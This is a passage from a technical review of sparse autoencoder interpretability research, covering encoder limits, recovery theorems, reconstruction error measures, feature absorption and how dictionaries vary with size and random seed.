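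The three-feature example shows why the usual encoder is inadequate. If at most two of cat, car and tree appear together, each activation lies in one of three wedges between neighbouring directions and has a unique non-negative code. The cat is present in the two wedges next to the cat direction, which together span 240 degrees. A ReLU latent is on where its linear score is positive, which is the region on one side of a straight line. No straight line separates a 240-degree wedge from the rest of the plane, so no ReLU latent is on exactly when the cat is present.

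TopK does somewhat better because whether it keeps a latent depends on the other latents' scores. For the image with both a cat and a car, where the true directions give readings of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, TopK with k = 2 selects the right pair but gives both at half their true strength. Doubling all the scores would correct the readings for this image but make them wrong for the image with only a cat.

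*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an SAE whose encoder is a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity must have an amortisation gap, even when compressed sensing theory guarantees that the codes are recoverable.

Nelson and colleagues measured how the encoder affects an SAE's stability across training runs. They generated activations from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions and trained SAEs from different random starting points, using a version of TopK that allows negative strengths. The resulting dictionaries nearly matched, with an average cosine similarity of 0.935 between paired entries. Yet for a typical activation, only 49% of the latents that either SAE activated were active in both. Applying a slower, step-by-step solver to the same dictionaries raised this to 91%, so the encoder was causing most of the disagreement.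 Agreement exceeded 99% when they used an encoder that refines its answer over five steps and added a training term that favours well-conditioned dictionaries.

On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the five-step encoder reduced reconstruction error but lowered agreement from 53% to 38%. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training such an encoder on real activations is a hard optimisation problem. Alternatively, real activations may not follow the forward model closely enough to have one best code. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

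The encoder also limits which concepts a single latent can track. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows that the encoder's architecture determines the shape of a latent's receptive field, the set of activations that switch the latent on. A latent can specialise in a concept only if the concept occupies a region of that shape. For a ReLU latent, as in the cat example, a flat boundary must separate activations with the concept from those without it. TopK adds the assumption that every input contains the same number of active features, however simple or complex the input is.

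A dictionary's decoder imposes its own geometry on the activations it rebuilds. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) explains that a standard SAE represents concepts as directions and rebuilds each activation inside a cone, where a concept can have any strength. Other dictionary methods represent concepts as points and rebuild each activation as a weighted average of a few landmarks. Both can produce a neat dictionary from the same activations, so getting one does not show which geometry the network uses.

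### Recovery when features almost never meet

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask when an SAE recovers the true features, not just a stable answer. They study a simplified SAE with no offset, whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder matrix. They assume that the features are independent and equally sparse, and that no two feature directions have a positive dot product, as in the cat, car and tree arrangement.

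As S approaches 1, meaning that each feature is almost always absent, the true directions become an optimal solution, and the SAE recovers the features' strengths correctly. If the SAE also has exactly as many latents as there are features, this solution is unique up to the order of the latents. In the limit, an input with any features almost always has just one, so there is no interference.

Outside that limit, Cui and colleagues show that the true directions can still minimise the loss while the codes are wrong. In one of their examples, three features with directions 120 degrees apart have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Part of this error is unavoidable with any method, because the three directions cancel when added equally. Strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 therefore give the same activation, and a perfect sparse coder would return those. The SAE's one-step encoder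 also misses the second feature.

Few SAEs operate near this limit. The theorem concerns inputs with at most one feature, but when 40 of an SAE's 4,096 latents are active, the input has 40 features, even though the average latent is off 99% of the time.

### Zero loss without a true feature

Tang and colleagues let the encoder and decoder have different weights, and their result is less reassuring. They simplify the loss by counting only inputs with a single feature present. This loss is zero exactly when the SAE reconstructs each feature direction perfectly on its own. When there are more latents than features, many settings of the weights achieve this, including some in which no latent matches any true feature. In one of their examples, with four true directions, the loss is close to zero but none of the learned directions matches a true one.

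A two-feature example shows how an SAE can reconstruct its input perfectly without isolating the true features. The feature cat is (1, 0) and the feature car is (0, 1). One latent has the score 2 × cat + car, and the other has the score cat + 2 × car. Both latents respond to both features, so neither tracks cat or car alone. But a decoder with entries (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3) recovers the input exactly, for any strengths of cat and car. This SAE and the correct one both have zero reconstruction error, so that measure can't be used to tell them apart.

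A sparsity penalty can distinguish the correct code from the mixed one, but Tang and colleagues leave it out of the loss they analyse. After the decoder entries are rescaled to length 1, the mixed code for a cat of strength 1 sums to 2.24, while the correct code sums to 1. An L1 penalty would therefore favour the correct code here, as would TopK with k = 1. Their theorem shows that good reconstruction alone proves nothing about the features, but it does not show that the full training objective of an L1 SAE has the same limitation.

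They also show how training can get stuck. In a TopK SAE with k = 1 and the same two features, one latent can respond to both features while the other never activates. The active latent's best decoder direction is halfway between cat and car, so the SAE reconstructs each feature as (0.5, 0.5). The squared error is 0.5 for each feature and 1 in total. Adjusting the encoder or decoder alone, without changing which features activate which latent, does not reduce the error, although the correct solution has zero error.

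The dead latent keeps the loss at 1. A single working latent can do no better, because if it learned cat perfectly, it would miss car altogether. Consistent with this, reinitialising dead latents in an experiment on Llama lowered the final loss. Tang and colleagues prove that traps of this kind exist for every achievable way of grouping several features under one latent, provided that each feature belongs to exactly one group, but they do not prove that training ends up in such a trap.

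The Linear Representation Bench tests what training does in practice, using synthetic activations that follow the forward model exactly. By default it has 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, each present 1% of the time. The test used SAEs with 16,000 latents and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's encoder direction had a similarity above 0.95 to the feature's true direction. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none of the features, and TopK recovered 85%. Tightening TopK to 32 active latents raised recovery to 100%, compared with 87% at 128. So wrong solutions with low error exist, but a strict enough sparsity rule avoided them on data that satisfied the premises.

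The benchmark lies outside the range where the theory's approximation is informative. Tang and colleagues bound the gap between the real loss and their simplified one by n²C(1 − S)², where n is the number of features and C is the largest squared error on any input. With 1,000 features and S = 0.99, the bound is 100C, which exceeds the largest possible error. An average of ten features are present at once rather than one. The benchmark results are useful evidence about SAEs, but they do not test the theorem.

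The proposed remedy, feature anchoring, ties some latents to directions the investigator already knows. It raised TopK's recovery of the remaining features from 85% to 88%. The gains reported for ReLU SAEs are hard to interpret. One experiment lists 85.5% recovery alongside an average best similarity of 0.292, and these figures cannot both be right if the similarity threshold for recovery is 0.95. On a real network, the investigator would also need some other way to find the anchors.

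### What an optimal dictionary must look like

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, works out what any dictionary must look like if it minimises reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. The analysis makes no assumption about how the activations arose, so the results apply whether or not the network contains sparse features. In that respect they resemble optics more than the recovery theorems do.

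The main condition relates the angle θ between the dictionary entries of two latents, A and B, to when the latents are active. At an optimum, −cos θ must lie within the range that B's activation covers while A is off, where B's activation is measured relative to its average and scaled so that its lowest value is −1. If B's activation varies widely while A is off, any angle is allowed.

If A is "dog" and B is "labrador", then B is off whenever A is off, so B's range shrinks to the single value −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two latents have the same direction and are one latent. An optimal L1 dictionary therefore cannot contain both a "dog" latent that responds to all dogs and a separate "labrador" latent, even if the network represents both.

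The penalty explains why a "dog" latent can stay inactive on pictures of labradors. If the "dog" and "labrador" directions are perpendicular and both features have strength 1, representing a labrador with two separate latents incurs a penalty of 2. A single latent pointing along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. The objective therefore favors giving labradors their own latent and keeping the "dog" latent inactive for them, a pattern researchers call feature absorption. An investigator who finds such a gap has found an artifact that the theory predicts, and should not conclude that the network fails to treat labradors as dogs.

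With enough latents, the L1 penalty can be reduced in the same way for every combination of concepts. If the cat and car directions are 120 degrees apart, an image containing both has a penalty of 2 with separate latents and 1 with a "cat next to car" latent. Dorrell uses an earlier mathematical result to show that, in a sufficiently wide dictionary, giving every data point its own latent is an optimal solution. Fewer latents are enough if some data points lie along the same ray from the SAE's offset, or so close to the offset that encoding them would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the reconstruction error. Larger dictionaries will therefore tend to keep splitting concepts, and the L1 objective does not determine where the splitting should stop.

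The theory also accounts for some pairs of latents that researchers had found in SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2. The latents in each pair point in opposite directions, and each is active on 10% to 50% of inputs. Dorrell solves the case of data that vary along a single dimension. If the variable is at its lowest value more than half the time, one latent is enough. Otherwise the optimum has two latents pointing in opposite directions, each active no more than half the time. The pair arises because codes cannot be negative, and it disappears in SAEs that allow negative codes.

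Dorrell tested the condition on angles with an L1 SAE trained on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, none of the roughly 14 million pairs violated it. Violations appeared when the same SAE processed activations from other layers, or text in French, German or programming languages. One latent that marked French loan words in English text was active across much of French Wikipedia. It was on whenever a certain grammatical latent was on, so the two formed a hierarchy. Checking for violations is therefore an easy way for users to test whether a dictionary still suits their data.

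The clean result on the original data is good evidence that the theory describes real SAEs, even though the theory assumes ideal codes and the SAE had an ordinary one-step encoder. The result is not evidence that the latents match features in the network, because any optimal dictionary must meet the conditions, whatever the activations contain. The conditions are also necessary for optimality but not sufficient, so a poor dictionary could meet them.

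### Which premises anyone can check

| Result | Checkable on a real network | Not checkable, or known to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Unique code from small overlaps (Donoho and Elad) | Overlaps and number of active latents in the learned dictionary; usually outside the limit | Whether the learned dictionary is the network's own |
| Unique code from restricted isometry | Only samples of the possible sets | The condition on all sets, which are too numerous |
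| Unique dictionary (Hillar and Sommer; Spielman and co-authors) | Number of entries, which fails Spielman's condition | Exact sparsity; for Hillar and Sommer, examples of every set |
| Nearly identical reruns (Nelson and colleagues) | Reconstruction error, isometry on observed sets, latents appearing apart, all on a sample | That the conditions hold for almost every input |
| Unavoidable amortisation gap | Form of the encoder, known by design | That sparse codes generated the activations |
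| True recovery (Cui and colleagues) | Shared weights and no offset, which many SAEs lack | Independence, extreme sparsity and overlaps of the true features |
| Zero loss without true features (Tang and colleagues) | Whether training adds a sparsity penalty | Exact linearity, independence and extreme sparsity |
| Conditions on optimal dictionaries (Dorrell) | Training objective; angles and activations of latents | That training reached an optimum, which a violation can refute but a pass cannot prove |

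An SAE's own measurements, including sparsity, are not a reliable way to fill in the last column. A TopK SAE set to 40 will have 40 active latents whether the network is using 5 features or 500. In L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, the number can vary between inputs, but its average still depends on how heavily the designer chose to penalise activity.

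## Reconstruction error and unexplained variance

Most theorems about SAEs assume that the reconstruction error is zero or close to it, but real SAEs always miss part of the activation. Researchers usually report how much they miss using two measures, one for the activation itself and one for the model's behaviour.

### The two usual measures

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the SAE with a very crude alternative, which is to return the average activation ā for every input:

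FVU = average of |a − â|² / average of |a − ā|².

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than predicting the average activation every time. Many papers report the explained variance, 1 − FVU, instead.

To measure the effect on behaviour, researchers run the language model, replace the activation at one layer with its reconstruction, and let the rest of the network continue from there. The model then predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) less well, so its prediction loss rises. The size of this rise is hard to judge by itself, so many papers convert it to the loss recovered. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, give the formula:

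loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss).

"Loss with zeros" is the loss when zeros replace the activation. If the normal loss is 2, the loss with the SAE is 2.5, and the loss with zeros is 12, the SAE recovers 95% of the gap between the normal loss and the loss with zeros.

Setting a layer to zero damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction can score well by comparison. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss against this baseline, but with it in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

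### What the averages hide

Both measures are averages over many tokens, so a rare feature hardly affects them. Suppose the activations have a total variance of 100, and one feature is active on 0.1% of tokens, always with strength 3. Its variance is 0.001 × 0.999 × 3², or about 0.009, which is 0.009% of the total. An SAE that explains 99% of the variance leaves a variance of 1 unexplained. If features are perpendicular and vary independently, so that their variances add up, it could omit this feature and 110 others like it. Prediction loss is also averaged over tokens, so if omitting the feature raises the loss by 2 where it is active, the average loss rises by only 0.002.

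*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) shows this happening on synthetic activations. The experiment used 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and each SAE had exactly 3,200 latents. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so the activations contained enough information to find them, at least in that case. BatchTopK, a variant, recovered 3 of the 3,200, even though it explained 67% of the variance. An SAE that explained 99% might miss far less, but the experiment shows that SAEs with the same FVU can differ greatly in which features they recover.

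Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while keeping each dictionary entry at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. These SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary training. The constraint still left room for learning, because an entry can meet it and have a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to its starting direction. When the random directions were fixed, the SAEs explained 58% of the variance, so learning the directions does matter.

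FVU can also look good because a single direction dominates the activations. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one direction accounts for 96.2% of the variance in the vision model DINOv2. SAEs trained on this model have an FVU of 0.013 overall but 0.343 on the remaining variance. The two figures are consistent, since 34.3% of the remaining 3.8% is 1.3% of the total. In the language model Pythia-1.4B, the leading direction carries 93–94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at layer 23, so the same FVU would mean very different things at different layers.

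Loss recovered can be just as uninformative on newer models. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports results for SAEs with about 64,000 latents on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. With one hundred times more training data, the loss recovered by a BatchTopK SAE rose only from 98.4% to 98.9%. The measured rate of feature absorption, as in the dog and labrador example, rose from 2.6% to 12%, a change that matters to anyone reading the latents.

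### Error and dictionary size

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and found that the error falls as a power law plus a constant. The conference version of the paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025), gives this fit for the best error at a given computing budget:

FVU = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084),

where C is the computation spent on the SAE as a fraction of the computation spent on training GPT-4. Halving the second term takes nearly 4,000 times as much computation, and no budget removes the 0.09.

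The value of the constant is uncertain because it comes from extending a curve beyond the data. Gao and colleagues also fitted the error as a function of the number of latents and the number active at once. With 128 active latents, that formula gives a constant of about 0.18. The constant describes only SAEs of practical size because, as Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide SAE with a latent for every possible activation would have no error. They suggest that the constant reflects structure that sparse dictionaries handle badly, or even noise in the activations.

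Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, derive the power law from assumptions about features. They assume that the i-th most common feature appears on a share of inputs proportional to 1/i^(1+α), that each latent captures one feature, and that every missing feature adds the same error whenever it appears. The best SAE with N latents then captures the N most common features. The remaining error is proportional to the summed frequencies of all the other features, which falls as 1/N^α.

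The outcome can be worse if some features occupy a circle or a curved surface instead of a single direction. An SAE can keep reducing its error on a circle by using more latents, each covering a shorter arc. Suppose the error on such a feature falls as 1/n^β when n latents cover it. If β is smaller than α, the best SAE uses most of its latents on common features of this kind and leaves few for rarer features. In a simulation with one such feature, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

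Michaud and colleagues do not know whether this happens in real networks, because nobody has measured α or β there. On some toy shapes, extra latents soon stopped helping, so the problem may not arise. The derivation also assumes that features occupy perpendicular subspaces and that each latent responds to only one feature, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions fail in practice. The derivation doesn't explain Gao and colleagues' constant either, because the reconstruction error in their model goes to zero as the SAE grows.

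### Which errors are predictable

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for patterns in what SAEs miss. They studied Google's Gemma 2 (2 billion and 9 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using the public SAE collections Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and skipped roughly the first 200 tokens of each, which SAEs reconstruct more easily, leaving about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the other 97,000.

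One regression predicted the squared size of the error, |a − â|², from the activation. It explained 70–95% of the variation, although it did worse in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the length of the activation, generally did much worse.

A small example shows why a linear regression might predict error size so well. Suppose the SAE omits two features whose directions are perpendicular to each other and to all the rest, and whose strengths are always 3 and 2 when present. The squared error is 9 if only the first is present, 4 if only the second is, and 13 if both are. A linear formula gives the same values: 3 times the activation's component along the first direction plus 2 times its component along the second. Errors made of missing features should therefore have predictable sizes, provided that the features are nearly perpendicular and their strengths don't vary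 too much.

Predicting the error vector itself, including its direction, was harder. The best linear map from the activation to the error explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance. It explained less for wider SAEs and for SAEs with more active latents.

Engels and colleagues call the part of the error that this map predicts "linear error" and the remainder "nonlinear error". An omitted feature produces linear error if its direction is perpendicular to the others, because a fixed projection of the activation then recovers it. Thresholds can produce nonlinear error. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 0.5 drops a feature of strength 0.4 but may reproduce one of strength 3 perfectly. The error is then 0 at strength 0, 0.4 at 0.4 and 0 at 3, which no straight line can match.

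In the middle layers, wider SAEs with the same sparsity had less linear error, but the nonlinear error stayed a roughly constant share of the activations' variance. The nonlinear error was smaller in SAEs with more active latents. In other layers it seemed to shrink somewhat with width, although Engels and colleagues had too few SAEs there to be sure. They highlight SAEs with about 60 active latents, which is close to current practice. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs for seven more recent models, uses 50 or 100.

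If the middle-layer pattern continues at larger widths, nonlinear error would make up much of the constant in the scaling law. Some linear error would remain, because the fitted curve for total error levels off above the nonlinear error. Larger SAEs tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

### Do the two parts differ?

Across 329 SAEs, Engels and colleagues found that the size of the nonlinear error was notably less predictable than that of the linear error. The two should be about equally predictable if nonlinear error consisted of missing features. They also took one SAE whose errors were about half linear and half nonlinear, and trained a new SAE on each half. The new SAEs left about 54% of the variance unexplained in the linear half and 59% in the nonlinear half. Latents from the linear half scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability.

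These differences are small. An SAE that explains 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error has found quite a lot of structure in it, so this part is not just noise. It also affects the language model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the prediction loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries fixed and replaced the one-step encoder with a slower search for a good code. This cut total FVU by 3–5% but left nonlinear error almost unchanged, so the amortisation gap is probably not the main source of that error. SAE reconstructions from earlier parts of the network helped somewhat more, predicting 4–14% of the nonlinear error.

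Engels and colleagues interpret the split by modeling the error as the sum of features the SAE has not learned, dense structure that no sparse dictionary could capture, and mistakes the SAE introduces. They suggest that the linear part is mostly unlearned features and dense structure, while the nonlinear part is mostly introduced mistakes.

They tested this on artificial activations whose components they could control. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as activations and added known amounts of noise to imitate dense structure and errors introduced by the SAE. The regression's estimates closely tracked the true amounts, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90. But the same method failed on sums drawn from 100,000 random directions. Even without noise, the estimate of nonlinear error traced a parabola as they hid more features, when it should have stayed flat. The interpretation therefore depends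 on real features being arranged much like SAE latents, an assumption built into the successful test.

O'Neill and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence that unlearned features cause much of the linear error. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, using layer 20 of the same two Gemma models. Specialised features are active more often when the training text covers a narrower subject. The feature in the earlier example was active on 0.1% of tokens and carried 0.009% of the variance. If it were active on 5% of medical tokens, it would carry about 0.43%, so learning it would reduce the SAE's reconstruction error much more.

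The medical SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs at every sparsity level, and they also recovered more of the loss. A linear map could predict less of their error, as expected if they had learned features that the general SAEs missed. O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear, but they also report a higher nonlinear FVU than for Gemma Scope. Because nonlinear FVU is a share of the activations' variance rather than of the error, a higher value means that the nonlinear error itself was larger. Specialised training seems to reduce the error from unlearned features, but these results are not evidence that it reduces the nonlinear error.

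### Whether SAE errors are unusually harmful

In 2024 Wes Gurnee reported that replacing a language model's activations with their SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more than moving each activation the same distance in a random direction. He called the reconstruction errors pathological, and the result puzzled many interpretability researchers. If SAEs lost only unimportant detail, one would expect their errors to do no more damage than random errors of the same size.

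Lee and Heimersheim (*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, 2024) reproduced the effect on GPT-2 small but argued that the comparison was unfair because Gurnee's random directions were equally likely to point anywhere, while real activations vary much more along some directions than others. The model responds less to a step in a random direction than to a step that resembles the differences between real activations.

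Lee and Heimersheim therefore tried more realistic random errors. In one version, they drew pairs of artificial activations with the same average and pattern of variation as real ones, and used the difference between the two as the direction of the error. In another, they used the difference between two real activations from other text, which is a combination of true feature directions if the linear representation hypothesis holds. An earlier study had used the difference between a random activation and the one under test, but this partly erases the original activation, which causes additional damage.

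Using the new directions closed most of the gap. At layer 6, random errors and SAE errors had nearly the same effect. Engels and colleagues summarise the reply by saying the gap disappears, but Lee and Heimersheim are more cautious because the match varied considerably between layers and they could not explain why.

The reply makes a special defect in SAEs much less likely, but FVU is still a poor measure of harm. It weights errors of a given size equally in every direction, while their effect on the model depends heavily on direction. For example, Lee and Heimersheim note that end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions, generally have large reconstruction errors but change the predictions little.

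### Fitted errors and derived errors

Opticians can calculate a lens's spherical aberration from its shape before anyone uses it. Engels and colleagues had to run trained SAEs, collect their errors and fit a linear map that predicts those errors from the model's activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, this map has nearly 17 million coefficients. It describes one SAE at one layer, and a different SAE needs a new fit.

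The form of some SAE errors follows from the design. An L1 penalty, for example, shrinks latent values. But shrinkage cannot explain most of the error Engels and colleagues measured. If the linear error were only shrinkage, it would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity of 1, but they found a similarity of around 0.5.

The fitted regularities still help predict error. A scaling law can forecast the total error of an SAE that nobody has trained yet, and a small SAE's errors indicate which tokens a larger one will reconstruct badly. Neither identifies the missing features, and the regularities predict poorly where in a network errors will be large. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs on Qwen3-4B explain notably less variance in the outputs of the middle feed-forward blocks than in those of the attention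 blocks. It suggests that the feed-forward blocks may encode more entangled features, but this is a guess made after seeing the result.

Michaud and colleagues' derivation is the best candidate for the start of an error theory, because it relates the error to a property of the network, the frequency of its features. In optics, the comparable inputs are the shape and refractive index of the glass, which a lens maker can measure separately. Nobody can yet measure feature frequencies in a language model without first deciding what the features are, and researchers usually use an SAE to decide.

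## Feature splitting and unstable dictionaries

Before training an SAE, researchers choose how many latents it will have, how many can be active at once, and its random initial weights. All three choices affect which latents appear and what they respond to, even though none is a fact about the network under study. If SAEs simply read out the network's features, a larger dictionary would contain all the features of a smaller one, plus others, and different initial weights would produce the same latents.

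### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting happens when several narrow latents in a larger SAE replace one broad latent in a smaller one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite an early example in which a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded text.

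Splitting does little harm if the narrow latents together cover everything the broad one did. Feature absorption is worse because the broad latent remains but does not fire on some inputs where a narrower latent does. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) found a clear case in an SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent fired on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead.

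They then asked the model for the first letter of "short" and removed latents one at a time. Removing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for S far more than removing any other. They had used a probe to find a "starts with S" direction, and the "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to it as the S latent's was. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly the same amount of that direction. After they deleted that component from the "short" latent, removing the latent had little effect. Anyone checking only the S latent would have wrongly concluded that the model did not represent "short" as starting with S.

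### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Dorrell's analysis showed that an optimal L1 dictionary can't keep a "dog" latent that fires on all dogs alongside a "labrador" latent. Chanin and colleagues' calculation shows how the reward for absorption depends on frequency. Suppose the parent feature "dog" is present in 25% of inputs and the child feature "labrador" in 5%, always together with "dog". Both have strength 1, and their directions, f₁ and f₂, are perpendicular. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. On a labrador, the "dog" latent has activation 1 − δ and the "labrador" latent has activation 1, with dictionary entry f₂ + δf₁. The reconstruction is

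(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂,

which is exactly right for every δ. The average total activation, which the L1 penalty charges for, is

0.05 × (2 − δ) + 0.20.

This falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. Partial absorption saves less, so training has no reason to stop halfway.

The calculation lets the child's dictionary entry grow longer than 1. If we rescale the entry to length 1, as most SAEs do, the average drops only to 0.27, but more absorption still always lowers the penalty.

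Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child's latent. The SAE had a latent for each feature, and the features were linear and sparse, so hierarchy alone was enough to cause the error.

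Absorption is less complete when feature strengths vary. A single latent combines parent and child in fixed proportions, so the parent latent has to make up any difference. When the experiment was changed to vary the parent's strength, the parent latent still activated at 0.22 when both features had strength 1, but it switched off when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. Tang and colleagues also show that hierarchies can cause training to get stuck in an absorbed solution, even with their simplified loss, which has no sparsity penalty.

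To count absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens whose first letter a probe could identify from the activation even though no latent for that letter activated. They counted a case only if a single other latent, aligned with the probe's direction, had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling. They found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. They think the method undercounts because it ignores partial absorption and absorption by several latents together. The probe is itself an interpretability tool, but the effect on spelling gives the count some support from the model's behaviour. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

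### Do dictionaries of different sizes agree?

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break into smaller parts). They compared eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, and two Gemma Scope SAEs.

Their first method, stitching, inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the stitched SAE represents the same thing twice, and the new latent should replace an old one. The larger SAEs contained many latents of both types, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete, having missed some information entirely rather than just describing it coarsely.

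Some latents in the larger SAEs each closely resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggests that they were combinations of those latents. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and shape, with two active per input. A larger one can use nine, one for each pairing such as "blue square", with one active per input. The larger SAE's representation is sparser, although the data contain only six independent properties.

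Leask and colleagues tested for such combinations by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the dictionary entries of the first. It broke down a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that larger latents are often not atomic and that users should choose the dictionary size that suits their task. The stitching result is stronger than the meta-SAE result, because a meta-SAE returns a sparse sum for any directions it receives. A readable breakdown of "Einstein" is therefore weak evidence that the network builds its representation of Einstein from those parts.

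### Do dictionaries with different seeds agree?

Even two SAEs of the same size can differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents one to one to maximize average similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents met this standard. In SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% did.

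Even across nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored highly on an automated test. A clear meaning therefore doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same latent.

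Agreement between SAEs rose with longer training and fell with more latents or more active latents. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies had found over 90% agreement between small L1 SAEs on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. An earlier study had used that collection to match latents between layers of Gemma 2, and its success may come partly from the shared seed.

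The disagreement may matter less than the percentages suggest. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares SAEs across seeds, models, layers, sizes and designs, and finds that the stable latents account for most of the SAE's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve predictions. The unstable ones have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. They also tend to lie in the same low-dimensional regions of activation space across runs. For example, if a network represents the days of the week as points on a circle, each run may place latents in the plane of that circle but point them at different angles. A user could trust the plane, because it recurs across runs, but should not read much into any single latent within it.

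### The wrong number of active latents

The number of latents that can be active at once also affects what the latents mean, and the designer can set it too high or too low. Suppose every input has one of three colours and one of three shapes, but the designer allows only one active latent. With six latents, one for each property, the reconstruction would always leave out either the colour or the shape. Nine latents, one for each combination, can reconstruct everything, so training favours them even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

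Allowing too many active latents is also a mistake because it permits solutions like the mixed cat and car latents described earlier, which a limit of one active latent would rule out.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) cites work by David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showing that the wrong sparsity setting produces latents with correlated directions. It reports the suggestion that designers could tune sparsity by looking for nearly perpendicular directions. This would help only if the network's own features are nearly perpendicular.

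Chanin and colleagues' letter tests show the effect. In SAEs with few active latents, the letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words. With more active latents, they caught more words but also fired on wrong ones. The best results came at around 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal because the results varied by letter.

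### Magnification and aperture

A larger dictionary can split a "mathematics" feature into "algebra" and "geometry", much as a microscope can show finer detail. Dictionary size is more like the microscope's aperture than its magnification, because the aperture determines which details the microscope can show. By Abbe's rule, if a grating's lines are visible with one objective, they are also visible with any objective of wider aperture, so widening the aperture adds fine detail and keeps the coarse detail.

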